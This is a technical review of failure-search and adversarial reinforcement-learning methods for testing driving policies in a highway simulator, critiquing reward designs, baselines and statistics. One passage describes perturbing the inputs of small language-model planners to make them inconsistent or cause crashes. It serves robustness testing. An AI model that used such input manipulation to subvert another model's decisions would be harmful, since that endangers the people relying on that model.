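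The sign of h(s) is a more serious problem. As printed, the reward grows with the distance, so the solver gets the most reward by keeping the road clear in front of the ego vehicle, which is the opposite of what a failure search needs. Du and Driggs-Campbell put a minus sign on the corresponding term in the general AST formula earlier in the paper, and they describe the distance measure as well suited to finding unsafe gaps. Most likely the experiment used the negative distance and the paper omitted the minus sign. But if the code matched the printed formula, the distance reward, which is the main baseline, was steering the solver away from failures.

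The Q-value reward comes from work on whether people trust robots. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) defined a critical state as one where acting at random would turn out much worse than acting optimally, which means the highest Q-value exceeds the mean by more than some threshold. They wanted to show people how a policy behaves in these few states to help them decide whether to use it and when to take over.

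In the main study, 60 participants judged two steering policies for a simulated highway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640. Participants who had seen ten critical states from each policy, selected using Q-values, chose to take control from the worse policy more often. Those who had watched a minute of ordinary driving or seen a random selection of states did not reliably make this distinction. Q-values can therefore be used to select states that are informative to a human viewer, even when the policies' crash rates are close.

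Du and Driggs-Campbell turned the criterion into a reward for the solver by dropping the threshold and using the difference itself. They also explain why this could mislead a failure search. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. Its Q-values for left, right, idle, accelerate and brake might be (2, 2, 9, 2, 5). The mean is 4 and the highest value is 9, so the reward is 5, even though the car is in no danger as long as it holds its speed, which is what the policy will do. If a crash is a moment away and no action will make much difference, the Q-values might be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5), with a mean of 1.1 and a reward of 0.4. The solver's reward is more than twelve times as large for the safe state as for the one just before the crash.

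Another problem, which follows from the study by Huang and colleagues, is that some of a policy's worst errors are in states that it wrongly treats as unimportant. Their example is a car that hasn't learned that stopping at a red light is critical. Its Q-values at the light are close together, so the solver gets very little reward for reaching that state, and the search tends to explore other states instead. Testers would most like to find these blind spots. A person looking through the policy's critical states can notice that there are no red lights among them, but the search cannot.

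Learned Q-values can also be wrong about how much an action matters. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) tests this in two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider, by rerunning each game with random actions in place of the agent's own for a set number of steps. The paper calls the average loss of reward true criticality and compares it with quick estimates from the agent's network. The estimate is the highest Q-value minus the lowest for a DQN-type agent, and the equivalent gap in log-probabilities for an agent that outputs action probabilities.

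Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship as noisy and weak. In Pong, one network seemed to underestimate the importance of a whole range of situations, even though the agent's average score was between 20 and 21 out of 21. A policy can therefore play almost perfectly and still give unreliable information about which moments matter. The estimates still had some use in Beamrider, where 47% of one agent's losses came in the 5% of moments the method rated as having the smallest safety margin. However, that result used log-probabilities, and a highway policy might behave quite differently from the agents in either game.

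Criticality would be high in the boxed-in example even if the Q-values were perfectly accurate, because random actions there would cause a crash. Criticality measures how much return the car would lose by acting at random, while the tester wants to know how much danger the car is in when it follows its policy. The highest Q-value is a closer measure of that danger. It is 9 in the boxed-in state and 1.5 before the crash, so a solver rewarded more when the highest Q-value was lower would have ranked the two states correctly without human labels. This solver would still miss the policy's blind spots, where the highest Q-value overestimates safety, but the comparison would have been easy to run and the study does not include it.

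### Training a classifier on human labels

For the third reward, Du and Driggs-Campbell used people's judgements of which states are dangerous. They collected runs from random simulation and from AST with the distance reward, which produces dangerous states more often. They split the runs into single states, had people label each one as dangerous or not, and built a training set with equal numbers of both.

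Each training example contains the ego vehicle's action, the actions of the eight cars around it, and the observation that the DQN receives, which covers only the positions and speeds of the five closest cars. For the other three cars that the solver controls, the classifier receives the manoeuvre but not the position, and "brake" provides very little information without the car's position. The DQN doesn't receive their positions either, so those three cars can't affect its choices until they are among the five closest.

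The equal split makes the classifier overestimate danger in ordinary driving. If dangerous states make up 10% of ordinary driving but 50% of the training set, a state that the classifier scores at 0.5 has only about a 10% chance of being dangerous in ordinary driving. The ranking of states stays the same, so the search can still tell more dangerous states from less dangerous ones. But the solver adds up scores over a whole run, so a long series of false alarms can produce a high total.

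The classifier is a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight, whereas a Bayesian network has a range of plausible values. It draws a new set of weights each time it processes a state, so repeated passes over the same state give somewhat different danger scores between 0 and 1. Their mean μ is the estimate of danger, and their variance σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. When σ² is high, the reward depends less on the classifier and more on the distance measure.

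Suppose five passes give scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.02. Let β be 30 and let the car ahead be 25 metres away, with the distance counted as negative so that smaller gaps earn more. The reward is

0.98 × 30 × 0.8 + 0.02 × (−25) = 23.5 − 0.5 = 23.0

The distance hardly matters, which seems right for a fairly confident classifier. With the sign as printed, the total would be 24.0.

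The distance also hardly matters when the classifier's confidence is low. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed μ(1 − μ), which is at most 0.25, so the distance term never gets more than a quarter of the weight. It gets that much only if half the passes give 0 and the other half give 1. In that case, with the same β and gap, the reward is 0.75 × 30 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 25 = 5.0. If the passes range evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, which most people would call unsure, the variance is only about 0.013 and the distance gets about 1% of the weight.

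A network that returns 0.5 on every pass has zero variance and therefore gets full weight, even though its score doesn't indicate whether the state is dangerous. The "hybrid" reward is therefore close to a pure classifier reward in practice. Multiplying the variance by 4 would let the distance alone determine the reward when the variance is at its maximum, but a network that always returns 0.5 would still get full weight. The weight would also have to depend on the mean score to account for that case.

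The total reward also depends on the length of the run. Each dangerous step adds reward and the crash adds none, so the solver gets the highest total by keeping the ego vehicle in danger for as long as possible and then having it crash just before time runs out. This fits the aim of finding runs with a lot of unsafe driving, but it also means the solver can choose a long, mildly dangerous run over a short, very dangerous one. With β = 30, and ignoring the small variance term, 40 steps with a score of 0.2 give a total of 240, while five steps with a score of 0.8 give 120.

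Du and Driggs-Campbell tested the search with classifiers trained on increasing amounts of labelled data, and performance levelled off at what they call a "reasonably tractable" number of labels. They mention domain experts in their title but don't report who did the labelling, how many people took part or how often they agreed. If one person calls a 20-metre gap at motorway speed dangerous and another calls it normal driving, the classifier learns some average of the two, and a different group of labellers could lead the search to different crashes.

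### What the search found

The test road was a straight, three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. The DQN had to drive fast without colliding. Du and Driggs-Campbell used tree search as the solver for every reward, and they used the same starting state when comparing the human-label reward with the distance reward.

They judged the results by the share of time steps that were unsafe under RSS, the safe-distance rules, in each run that ended in a crash. This is a sensible check on the human-label reward because the RSS formulas were not used to train the classifier.

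The Q-value reward made little difference. Its failures contained slightly more RSS violations than those from the distance reward, but the two distributions had similar shapes, with peaks in about the same places. This fits the objection about boxed-in states but doesn't prove that they were the reason.

The human-label reward did better than the distance reward when Du and Driggs-Campbell compared them from two starting states. In both cases, it shifted the distribution towards more violations and raised the highest share of unsafe steps. From the second starting state, the median share of unsafe steps was 32% with the human-label reward and 21% with the distance reward, or about six unsafe steps rather than four in a 20-step run.

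Du and Driggs-Campbell argue that the comparison favoured the baseline, if anything, because the distance reward and the RSS check both concern the gap to the car ahead. This is partly true, but the distance reward ignores speed, which greatly affects the gap RSS requires. With the parameters from the earlier worked example, a car at 20 m/s behind one at 30 m/s needs a gap of about 25 metres, while a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs about 134 metres. At 30 metres, only the first pair is safe, but both get the same distance reward. A human labeller shown the speeds would probably see the difference, and the classifier's inputs include the speeds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from taking speed into account, which a formula can do without labels.

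The crashes themselves are of some use to a developer. Du and Driggs-Campbell looked closely at one typical run from each reward:

- With the distance reward, the ego vehicle drove fast and too close to the car in front, and changed lanes in a way that lost its safe gap to the car ahead.
- With the Q-value reward, it made three unsafe lane changes. In two of them it cut in so sharply that another car had to brake hard.
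- With the human-label reward, it both followed too closely and cut in, in a run that contained more dangerous moments than either of the others. They also report higher speeds and smaller minimum gaps.

Cutting in on another driver looks like the policy's own mistake, so a developer could act on it, for instance by penalizing the policy for forcing other cars to brake. But these examples are three runs, and the Q-value one comes from a different set of results than the other two. They illustrate the kinds of failure found, but can't show which reward leads to finding a given kind more often.

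People also labelled the states in the failure runs. Runs found with the human-label reward had more states that people considered dangerous, as one would expect, since the solver had been maximizing a prediction of those labels. This shows that the search worked, and perhaps that the solver couldn't easily exploit errors in the classifier, but it isn't independent evidence that the failures are more serious. Du and Driggs-Campbell also call these failures more diverse because the share of dangerous states varied more from run to run. That share could range from 10% to 90% across runs that all end in essentially the same rear-end collision, so its variation doesn't show that the search found new kinds of failure. Corso and colleagues, including Du and Driggs-Campbell, had already measured differences between trajectories directly, and that measure would have suited the claim better.

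### How much of the gain comes from the labels

The biggest omission is a random baseline. Du and Driggs-Campbell argue that random search struggles because failures are rare, but they don't report how often this DQN fails when the background cars act at random. It may fail often, since the baseline DQN in Shu and colleagues' highway-env tests did so even with background cars driving normally. Eight nearby cars that change lanes and brake at random should be considerably harder to handle. If random actions also make the DQN crash in most episodes, guided search isn't needed to find failures and is useful only if it finds better ones.

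Some of the classifier's training data came from random simulation, so at least part of the data for a comparison already existed. Du and Driggs-Campbell could have calculated the median share of unsafe steps in the random runs that ended in a crash. A median near 21% would suggest that the human-label reward was useful, while one near 32% would mean that the labels did no better than chance and that the distance reward was simply poor.

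A reward based on RSS is also missing, although Corso and colleagues had already used one. It would need no labels and would account for speed. Comparing the two rewards on the RSS measure alone would favour the RSS reward, but people could also label both sets of failures without knowing which search had produced them. If the human-label reward still did better, the labels would have captured something the formula leaves out.

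Differences in run length could also explain part of the result. Six unsafe steps make up 21% of a 28-step run and 32% of a 19-step run, so the share can rise by half with no extra unsafe driving. If the distance counts as negative, every step lowers the solver's total reward and an early crash scores best, whereas the human-label reward favours a late one. Du and Driggs-Campbell don't give the lengths of the runs, so the effect could have made the human-label reward look either better or worse.

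The number of failures is also unknown, because the histograms are normalized and show only the fraction of failures in each range. There is no comparison at equal effort either. The human-label reward requires simulation to collect training data, hours of people's time for labelling, and several passes through a network at every step. The same effort could have gone into a longer search with the distance reward.

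Two starting states are few for a policy that will encounter thousands of traffic arrangements. Finding many crashes from one starting state doesn't make up for this, because tree search keeps returning to promising beginnings, so its runs often share their first several steps. A hundred such crashes may provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. The two starting states already gave differently shaped distributions (one with several peaks, the other with one), which suggests results depend a lot on where the cars begin. Running the same comparison from 50 random starting states and counting how often each reward does better would be far more convincing.

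Finally, the study doesn't establish that the failures are valid. An RSS violation can begin when a background car cuts in and leaves the ego vehicle too little room, and the solver isn't penalised for causing this. The human labels don't show which car caused the danger either. Du and Driggs-Campbell describe their failures as showing more misbehaviour by the ego vehicle. The lane changes in their examples support this, but the share of unsafe steps isn't enough to show it. Replaying the last few decisions with every alternative action would have identified many of the avoidable crashes.

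In both comparisons, the human-label reward still moved an independent safety measure in the right direction, which is some evidence that people's judgements can guide a search through a very large set of joint actions. It is much weaker evidence that a tester should pay for labels, because nobody tried the cheaper alternatives.

### Later work

Du continued with failure search in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous system safety* (Du, 2023). Its later chapters use similar search techniques to compare two policies by finding short examples of how their behaviour differs.

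A later study from Driggs-Campbell's group also used AST and highway-env. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tested small open language models rather than reinforcement-learning driving policies. The models read a description of the traffic and choose one of the same five manoeuvres. The solver changes the models' input and does not control the other cars. It can remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, add noise, shuffle the order of the details, take away worked examples, or switch between a cautious and an aggressive instruction.

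This makes the search much smaller. The solver chooses which of the four kinds of information to keep (15 ways, since it must keep at least one), which of two instructions to use, and whether to turn each of three options on or off, which gives 15 × 2 × 8 = 240 settings. The model answers five times for each setting the solver tries. One version of the reward is the increase in how much the answers vary, so the solver looks for descriptions that make the model inconsistent. Another version uses the driving reward to look for answers that lead to a crash.

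The 240 settings are few enough to search almost completely, so the study can compare a limited search with a nearly exhaustive one, which wasn't possible in the DQN experiment. For one of the variety-based rewards, the table gives the share of visited settings in which the model chose at least three different manoeuvres in five answers, averaged over 20 traffic situations.

| Language model | Large search, up to all 240 settings | Deep search, about 60 settings | Shallow search, about 60 settings |
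| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 20% | 20% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches are efficient because they match the large one with a quarter of the settings. Random selection could also explain this result. If tree search were steering towards settings that confuse the model, those settings should make up a higher share of the small searches than of the large one. The shares are about the same, as would be expected from picking 60 settings at random. The search may still have been better than random selection at finding the most extreme cases, which this measure doesn't count, but a random baseline was needed to test that.

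Chakraborty and colleagues used these findings to write misleading descriptions for new situations. The descriptions made Qwen crash in some episodes but not consistently, and they suggest that 20 situations were too few to generalize from. For future work, they propose controlling the other cars over several steps and combining this with changes to the description.

*Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to hand-written rewards. It criticizes failure-search methods that depend on an explicit cost formula, because these methods often overlook the causes and variety of the failures. Active learning means choosing the next example to test or label by how informative it is likely to be. It would suit the highway classifier well, because the tester could use the variance, which has little effect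 on the reward, to choose which states to show people next.

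## A lead car trained to cause collisions, compared with one acting at random

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the kind of comparison that Du and Driggs-Campbell left out. They tested a DQN driving policy behind a car that chose its manoeuvres at random, then behind a car driven by a second DQN trained to cause collisions. The tested policy crashed in 39% of episodes behind the random car, in 95% behind the trained one, and almost never behind a rule-based car.

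### Two cars on a two-lane road

The experiment uses highway-env with two lanes and no other traffic. The ego vehicle always starts behind the lead car. Starting lanes and speeds are random, with speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. Each car observes the position and velocity of both cars and chooses among the usual five meta-actions once a second for at most 30 seconds.

The ego vehicle first learned to drive behind a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, with the simulator's standard reward for speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions. Doreste and colleagues trained ten versions for 2,000 episodes each, tested each in ten runs of 2,000 episodes, and kept the one with the lowest failure rate. The ten versions failed in 1% of test episodes on average, and the chosen one's failure rate rounds to zero. All the attacks target this one network, so it is unknown from them whether the other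 nine are equally vulnerable.

The adversary (the trained lead car) starts with a copy of the ego vehicle's network weights, so it can drive from the start of training. A tester with only black-box access couldn't copy those weights. The ego vehicle's weights stay fixed while the adversary trains.

### What the adversary earns

At every step the adversary earns a driving-quality reward plus an approach reward. The driving-quality reward is the ego vehicle's own reward without the collision penalty. If the rescaling follows the published rule, it runs from 0 at 20 m/s in the left lane to 1 at 30 m/s in the right lane. The approach reward depends on how the two cars are moving:

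| Situation | Approach reward |
| --- | --- |
| The adversary is pulling away from the ego vehicle | −(difference in speed) − 0.01 |
| The cars' sideways speeds differ | −(difference in sideways speed) / 3 |
| The gap is closing and neither of the above applies | 1 / (1 + distance) |

With speeds in m/s, the adversary receives a penalty of 5.01 for pulling away at 5 m/s. The reward for closing in is only 0.05 at a distance of 20 metres and 0.09 at 10 metres. The penalty for sideways movement is milder because the adversary may need to change lanes to get in front of the ego vehicle.

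A collision ends the episode and gives the adversary a bonus equal to a tenth of its total reward so far. If the approach reward was zero or negative at any step, the bonus is a tenth of the driving-quality reward alone. Doreste and colleagues preferred this to a fixed bonus because rare, large rewards can disrupt training.

The search was meant to find valid failures, which a better policy could have avoided. The driving-quality reward should discourage reckless behaviour, since the lead car earns less for speed when it brakes in front of the ego vehicle. The episode also ends as a success for the ego vehicle once it overtakes, so the lead car can't drop behind and ram it.

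The overtaking rule works as intended, but the driving-quality reward is a weak safeguard against unavoidable collisions because it depends on the adversary's speed and lane, which have little to do with whether the ego vehicle can escape. The reward even increases when the adversary swerves into the right lane just ahead of the ego vehicle. Doreste and colleagues did not train an adversary without this reward, so there is no evidence that it made unavoidable collisions rarer.

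The printed formulas also don't explain why the adversary causes collisions. If it stays ahead of the ego vehicle at 30 m/s in the right lane, it earns about 1 per step, or 30 over a full episode. A collision after three steps earns at most 6.6, with both rewards at their maximum throughout, and realistically between 1 and 3. Doreste and colleagues define the return as the plain sum of the rewards, so driving on should be the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.8, driving on is worth about 5, still more than a collision would realistically earn. Yet the trained adversary slows down and causes a collision after about three steps. Perhaps the penalties for pulling away in the opening seconds outweigh the later rewards, or the code differs from the formulas. It's hard to say which part of the reward made the training work.

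Doreste and colleagues consider a smooth reward essential. They contrast their work with Sharif and Marijan's *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies* (2021), where the adversary earns a reward only for collisions. They did not try a collision-only reward. It might have been enough here, because a lead car acting at random already causes a collision in four episodes out of ten, which gives an adversary many collisions to learn from.

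### Measuring the advantage over random actions

Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries for 2,000 episodes each, then tested each one in ten runs of 2,000 episodes. The random car picks one of the five meta-actions with equal probability every second, and they ran it for the same number of test episodes.

| Ego vehicle | Lead car | Average failure rate | Lowest and highest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
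| Original | Rule-based | 0.00 | one ego version |
| Original | Random | 0.39 | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| Original | Trained adversary | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Retrained | Strongest adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The random lead car changes lanes about once every five seconds, because one of its two lane-change commands is always available on a two-lane road. The ego vehicle had trained only behind an orderly car, and these lane changes were enough to raise its failure rate from about zero to 39%, so finding this weakness did not require training an adversary.

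Doreste and colleagues compared the two lead cars with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the failure rates of all the runs together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups so clearly. For every adversary, they report a p-value of 10⁻⁵ and an effect size of 1.00. The effect size is the probability that a run with the adversary has a higher failure rate than a run with the random car.

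These are the most extreme results that a comparison of ten runs with ten others can give. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 runs into two groups of ten, and only two of them put all the higher rates in one group, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. But the p-value and effect size are poor measures of how large the advantage is. Over 2,000 episodes, a failure rate near 40% varies by only about one percentage point from run to run, so an adversary that succeeded 45% of the time would probably have produced the same p-value and effect size. The failure rates are better evidence of the size of the advantage, since even the weakest of the ten adversaries reached 90%.

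The test budgets are equal, but they don't count the adversary's 2,000 training episodes. A tester who spent all 4,000 episodes on the random car would expect about 1,560 collisions. The adversary causes about 1,900 in its 2,000 test episodes alone, and the total is higher if the tester also keeps the collisions from training. Without those, the adversary needs about 1,400 test episodes to match the random car's total over the same number of episodes, counting training. Measuring the budget in simulated seconds instead of episodes would probably favor the adversary, because its test episodes last only about three seconds.

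A tester who wants just one crash doesn't need to train an adversary. The random car takes between two and three episodes on average to cause a crash, and ten episodes have a 99% chance of including at least one. Training an adversary makes sense if the tester needs thousands of collisions, for instance to retrain the policy, or if the adversary finds failures that random actions miss.

The experiment doesn't show whether the trained adversary finds kinds of collision that a random car would miss. Doreste and colleagues show two kinds caused by the adversary. In one, both cars change lanes at the same moment and the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. In the other, the ego vehicle keeps its lane and the adversary cuts in front of it. A car that changes lanes at random could easily cause both. Doreste and colleagues don't describe the random car's collisions or count how many kinds either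 car caused, so the 1,900 collisions may be many repetitions of two mistakes.

### Retraining teaches the car to drive slowly

Doreste and colleagues then froze the adversary that produced the highest failure rate and resumed training the ego vehicle behind it, again in ten runs of 2,000 episodes each. In testing, all ten retrained versions had a failure rate of 0.00.

Doreste and colleagues tracked both cars' speeds over 100 episodes that started at 25 m/s. Before retraining, the ego vehicle sped up while the adversary slowed down, and they collided. After retraining, the ego vehicle dropped to 20 m/s, the lowest speed available, and stayed there, a strategy the researchers call "drive slow, drive safe". Every episode lasted the full 30 seconds, which means the ego vehicle never overtook, because overtaking would have ended the episode early.

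It works because neither car can drive slower than 20 m/s, the simulator's default minimum. When both are at that speed, the car in front cannot shrink the gap. Another round of adversary training would therefore probably find no collisions, however good the adversary, even though the retrained car would still hit a stationary car.

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), an adversarial lead car tried to make the car behind crash into it, and it found collisions more easily when it could drive at lower speeds. One of its strategies was to alternate between high and low speeds until the follower accelerated hard and came close, then brake as hard as it could. An adversary that can't go below 20 m/s can only use a mild version of this strategy.

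The ego vehicle's reward also makes slow driving attractive. Even at 20 m/s in the left lane, the car earns 0.67 per second after rescaling, so its total reward grows for as long as the episode continues. Thirty seconds at minimum speed earn at least 20, while overtaking at top speed after five seconds earns at most 5, because the episode then ends. With a discount factor of 0.8, the two totals are about equal. If the learning algorithm treats overtaking as the end of all reward, as it would a crash, then the rule that ends the episode after an overtake, which protects the ego vehicle from being rammed, also discourages it from overtaking.

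Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) had similar trouble in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they also trained cars with five meta-actions in highway-env. They first rewarded the car for every second at a positive speed, which taught it to avoid collisions but made it "too conservative". They then rewarded it only for accelerating or driving at top speed.

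Doreste and colleagues propose changing the collision weight instead, from −1 to −0.5 or −0.1, to produce a bolder car. Because of the rescaling, this would also cut the reward for one second at 20 m/s in the left lane from 0.67 to 0.50 or 0.17. That cut could matter as much as the weaker collision penalty. With a weight of −0.1 and a discount factor of 0.8, driving fast for three seconds and then crashing could earn more reward than driving at minimum speed for 30 seconds.

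The biggest gap in the retraining experiment is that Doreste and colleagues don't report how the retrained car drives behind any other lead car. It may have become needlessly slow behind the rule-based car, and it may or may not have improved on 39% behind the random one. Testing it behind both would require only the existing networks and lead cars, and would show whether retraining produced a safer driver or one that drives at 20 m/s whatever the traffic.

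### How many of the crashes were avoidable

The strongest adversary made the original ego vehicle crash in practically every episode, but the retrained versions almost always avoided crashing against it, with the same five actions and starting conditions drawn in the same way. Nearly all of the original crashes must therefore have been avoidable, at least for a policy that slows down from the beginning. Doreste and colleagues did not test the retrained car against the other nine adversaries.

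Doreste and colleagues seem to contradict this when they state that the lead car starts 0.5 to 2 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle is 5 m/s faster, it covers 2 metres in 0.4 seconds, well before its second decision. Braking at once wouldn't prevent a collision. The speed controller in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* sets the acceleration to the difference between target and current speed, divided by 0.6 seconds, so an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that chooses SLOWER behind a car at a steady 25 m/s still closes the gap by 3 metres before their speeds match.

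The 2-metre figure can't be a literal distance between the cars' positions. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* sets each car's length at 5 metres, so two cars in the same lane with positions 2 metres apart would overlap from the start. With random lanes, this overlap should occur in about half of all episodes, yet the original ego vehicle had a failure rate of about zero behind the rule-based car.

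More likely, 0.5 to 2 is the simulator's spacing factor, which has no unit. The Farama Foundation sets it to 2 by default and to 1.5 in a faster version of the highway scenario, whose 5 simulation steps a second and 30-second episodes match the experiment. The simulator converts the factor into a distance in metres:

gap = factor × (12 + speed) × e^(−lanes/8)

The simulator then varies this spacing by up to 10% either way. On a two-lane road at 25 m/s, factors of 0.5 and 2 put the cars' centres about 14 and 58 metres apart, leaving about 9 and 53 metres of clear road between them. This is inferred from the simulator's code, as Doreste and colleagues do not mention a factor.

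If it is right, the ego vehicle usually had room to brake. In the worst start, it travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. Choosing SLOWER twice brings it down to about the same speed and closes the gap by about 11 metres. Only the shortest gaps are too small for that, and only when both cars start in the same lane with nearly the largest possible speed difference. This fits the retrained car's results much better than a gap of 2 metres does.

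"Avoidable" covers very different mistakes. Some crashes may have been avoidable by braking until the last second, which would point to a poor reaction. Others may have been avoidable only by never trying to pass the lead car, and few people would call trying to pass a driving error. Episodes last about three decisions, so replaying all 125 action sequences would cover a typical crash from the start and show how late the policy could still have avoided it.

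Another way to check whether a situation was solvable is to put a more capable driver in the ego vehicle's place. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) do this for policies with continuous steering and acceleration, using a rule-based expert that is given the other vehicles' future paths. They count a situation as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. A success shows that an escape existed, though perhaps only for a driver with that information. A failure is weaker evidence, because another driver might have succeeded.

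The expert failed in 606 of the situations from Mei and colleagues' original generator, or about 4%. After they trained the generator to prefer solvable situations, it failed in only 20. The situations stayed about as close to collision, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after this training. Mei and colleagues warn that training on unsolvable situations makes policies overly cautious. The highway experiment suggests that training on situations with avoidable collisions can also make policies overly cautious when the reward for slow driving is high.

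The 85% requirement also rules out avoiding collisions by making little progress. At 20 m/s, a car covers 600 metres in 30 seconds, two-thirds of the 900 metres it covers at 30 m/s. If the route were 900 metres long, the retrained ego vehicle would fail the requirement at 20 m/s even without a collision.

A tester can also restrict the adversary directly. *ARC* (2021) limits the actions and states of an adversarial lead car so that the car behind can prevent every collision. These limits are a firmer safeguard than a reward for driving quality, which an adversary can forgo to cause a crash. The 20 m/s minimum speed in the highway experiment works similarly, although Doreste and colleagues don't present it as a safeguard.

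## Alternating attack and retraining: the CRASH experiments

Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, tested what happens when new adversaries train against a retrained car. In each of five cycles, they trained an adversarial car to hit the ego vehicle, froze the adversary, and then trained the ego vehicle to avoid it. When each side trained only against the other's latest version, the ego vehicle learned to avoid the newest adversary but still crashed often against older ones.

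### The adversary and its reward

The experiment uses highway-env with two lanes, one ego vehicle and one adversary. The adversary starts in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle: directly ahead or behind, diagonally ahead or behind on either side, or alongside on either side. Either a DQN or the simulator's rule-based driver (IDM with MOBIL) controls the ego vehicle.

The adversary is a double DQN, a variant that corrects a bias in ordinary DQNs. An ordinary DQN computes its training target from the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose all five manoeuvres are really worth 10 and the network estimates them at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The target then uses 12. In a double DQN, one network chooses the action and another supplies its value:

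target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

If the two networks' errors are unrelated, the second network's estimate for the chosen action will be 10 on average. In practice, the second network is the slowly updated copy that ordinary DQNs also use, so the two networks share some errors and part of the bias remains. The training formula in the CRASH paper swaps the two networks' roles, which is probably a misprint.

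The adversary's reward at each step is

reward = 400 · collision + 4 · r_x + 1 · r_y

where collision is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and r_x and r_y depend on whether the cars are closing in along the road and across it. Both use a signed time to collision λ, the difference in position divided by the difference in speed. An adversary 20 metres behind and 5 m/s faster has λ = −20/5 = −4 seconds. One that is 20 metres ahead and 5 m/s slower has λ = 20/(−5), also −4 seconds. A negative λ therefore means that the cars are approaching each other, whichever is in front. The reward along the road is

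r_x = −sign(λ) / (1 + e^(a − bλ))

and r_y has the same form. Kulkarni and colleagues don't give the constants a and b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the adversary earns 0.02 when a collision is 4 seconds away and 0.27 when it is 1 second away. Moving away at λ = +4 costs it 0.98. For any positive b, moving away costs more than approaching at the same time to collision earns, so the formula mostly discourages the adversary from leaving.

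Kulkarni and colleagues first tried rewarding collisions alone, with the rule-based driver as the ego vehicle. An adversary that always started behind and to the left quickly learned to speed up and hit the ego vehicle from behind. Learning became much slower as they added more starting positions. A few FASTER commands can produce a collision from behind, so the adversary soon finds the reward while acting at random. An adversary that starts in front has to cut in or slow down when the ego vehicle can't brake in time. Until it manages this, a near miss gets the same zero reward as driving away. The approach terms give it a learning signal in those episodes.

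With the chosen weights, the adversary is unlikely to pass up a collision to keep collecting reward from the approach terms. These terms add up to less than 5 per step, so even a perfect approach would take more than 80 steps to earn as much as one crash. This avoids a problem in the formulas Doreste and colleagues printed, where continuing to drive appeared to earn more than colliding.

The evidence for these exact weights is weak, though. Kulkarni and colleagues compared three settings by plotting the adversary's total reward, which depends on the weights. An adversary that crashes every time gets about 400 with one setting and about 100 with another, so large weights look better on the chart even if the collision rates are equal. Plotting collision rates would have avoided this.

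### Nearly every episode ends in a crash

With the full reward and all eight starting positions, the trained adversary hit the rule-based ego vehicle in 97% of episodes and the DQN in 90%, averaged over ten training runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, or roughly 400,000 episodes, about 200 times as many as each adversary received in the lead-car experiment. The adversary may have needed far fewer, but the amount of training matters when comparing this result with methods that use less simulation.

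Kulkarni and colleagues also don't include a random baseline. A quarter of episodes start with the cars side by side, where an adversary choosing at random has a one-in-five chance of changing lanes into the ego vehicle at its first decision. In the earlier experiment, a random lead car caused collisions in 39% of episodes, even though it always started in front. The trained adversary probably does much better than chance, but we can't tell by how much from the 97% and 90% figures alone.

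The collision rates also include crashes that the adversary caused. Three of the eight starting positions are behind the ego vehicle, and no rule stops the adversary from ramming it. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) used a similar two-lane set-up with one adversary but counted only valid failures. It discarded a collision if the adversary accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, which excludes the strategy that the CRASH adversary learned most easily. It also discarded collisions that happened after the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. Its genetic search over the adversary's actions found clearly more valid failures than a random adversary did.

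Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that some collisions are more informative than others, and propose rewarding those where the ego vehicle is clearly at fault. Without that distinction, the rule-based driver's higher collision rate doesn't mean that it drives worse than the DQN. The rule-based driver, IDM, controls its speed based on the gap to the car ahead, so it has little protection against a car closing in from behind.

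*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) found the opposite order. The ego vehicle had to change lanes among adversarial cars, and the rule-based driver crashed less than the learned one, mostly because it got stuck and never completed the manoeuvre. Waiting helps a car avoid crashes when it has to merge, but not when another car rams it from behind. Which kind of driver looks safer therefore depends a lot on what the adversary can do.

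### Three ways to choose opponents

The retraining experiment uses the DQN as the ego vehicle. In each of the five cycles, the adversary trains first, then the ego vehicle, which produces five adversaries and five retrained ego vehicles. Kulkarni and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents.

In the simplest scheme, each side trains only against the latest version of the other. The uniform scheme keeps every earlier version in a pool and draws one with equal probability for each episode. The last scheme is more likely to draw opponents with a high Elo rating.

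Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result, and a player who does better than predicted gains points. In CRASH, a collision is a win for the adversary and an episode without one is a win for the ego vehicle. Every newcomer starts at 1,000 and plays 100 episodes against each member of the opposing pool. The formulas are

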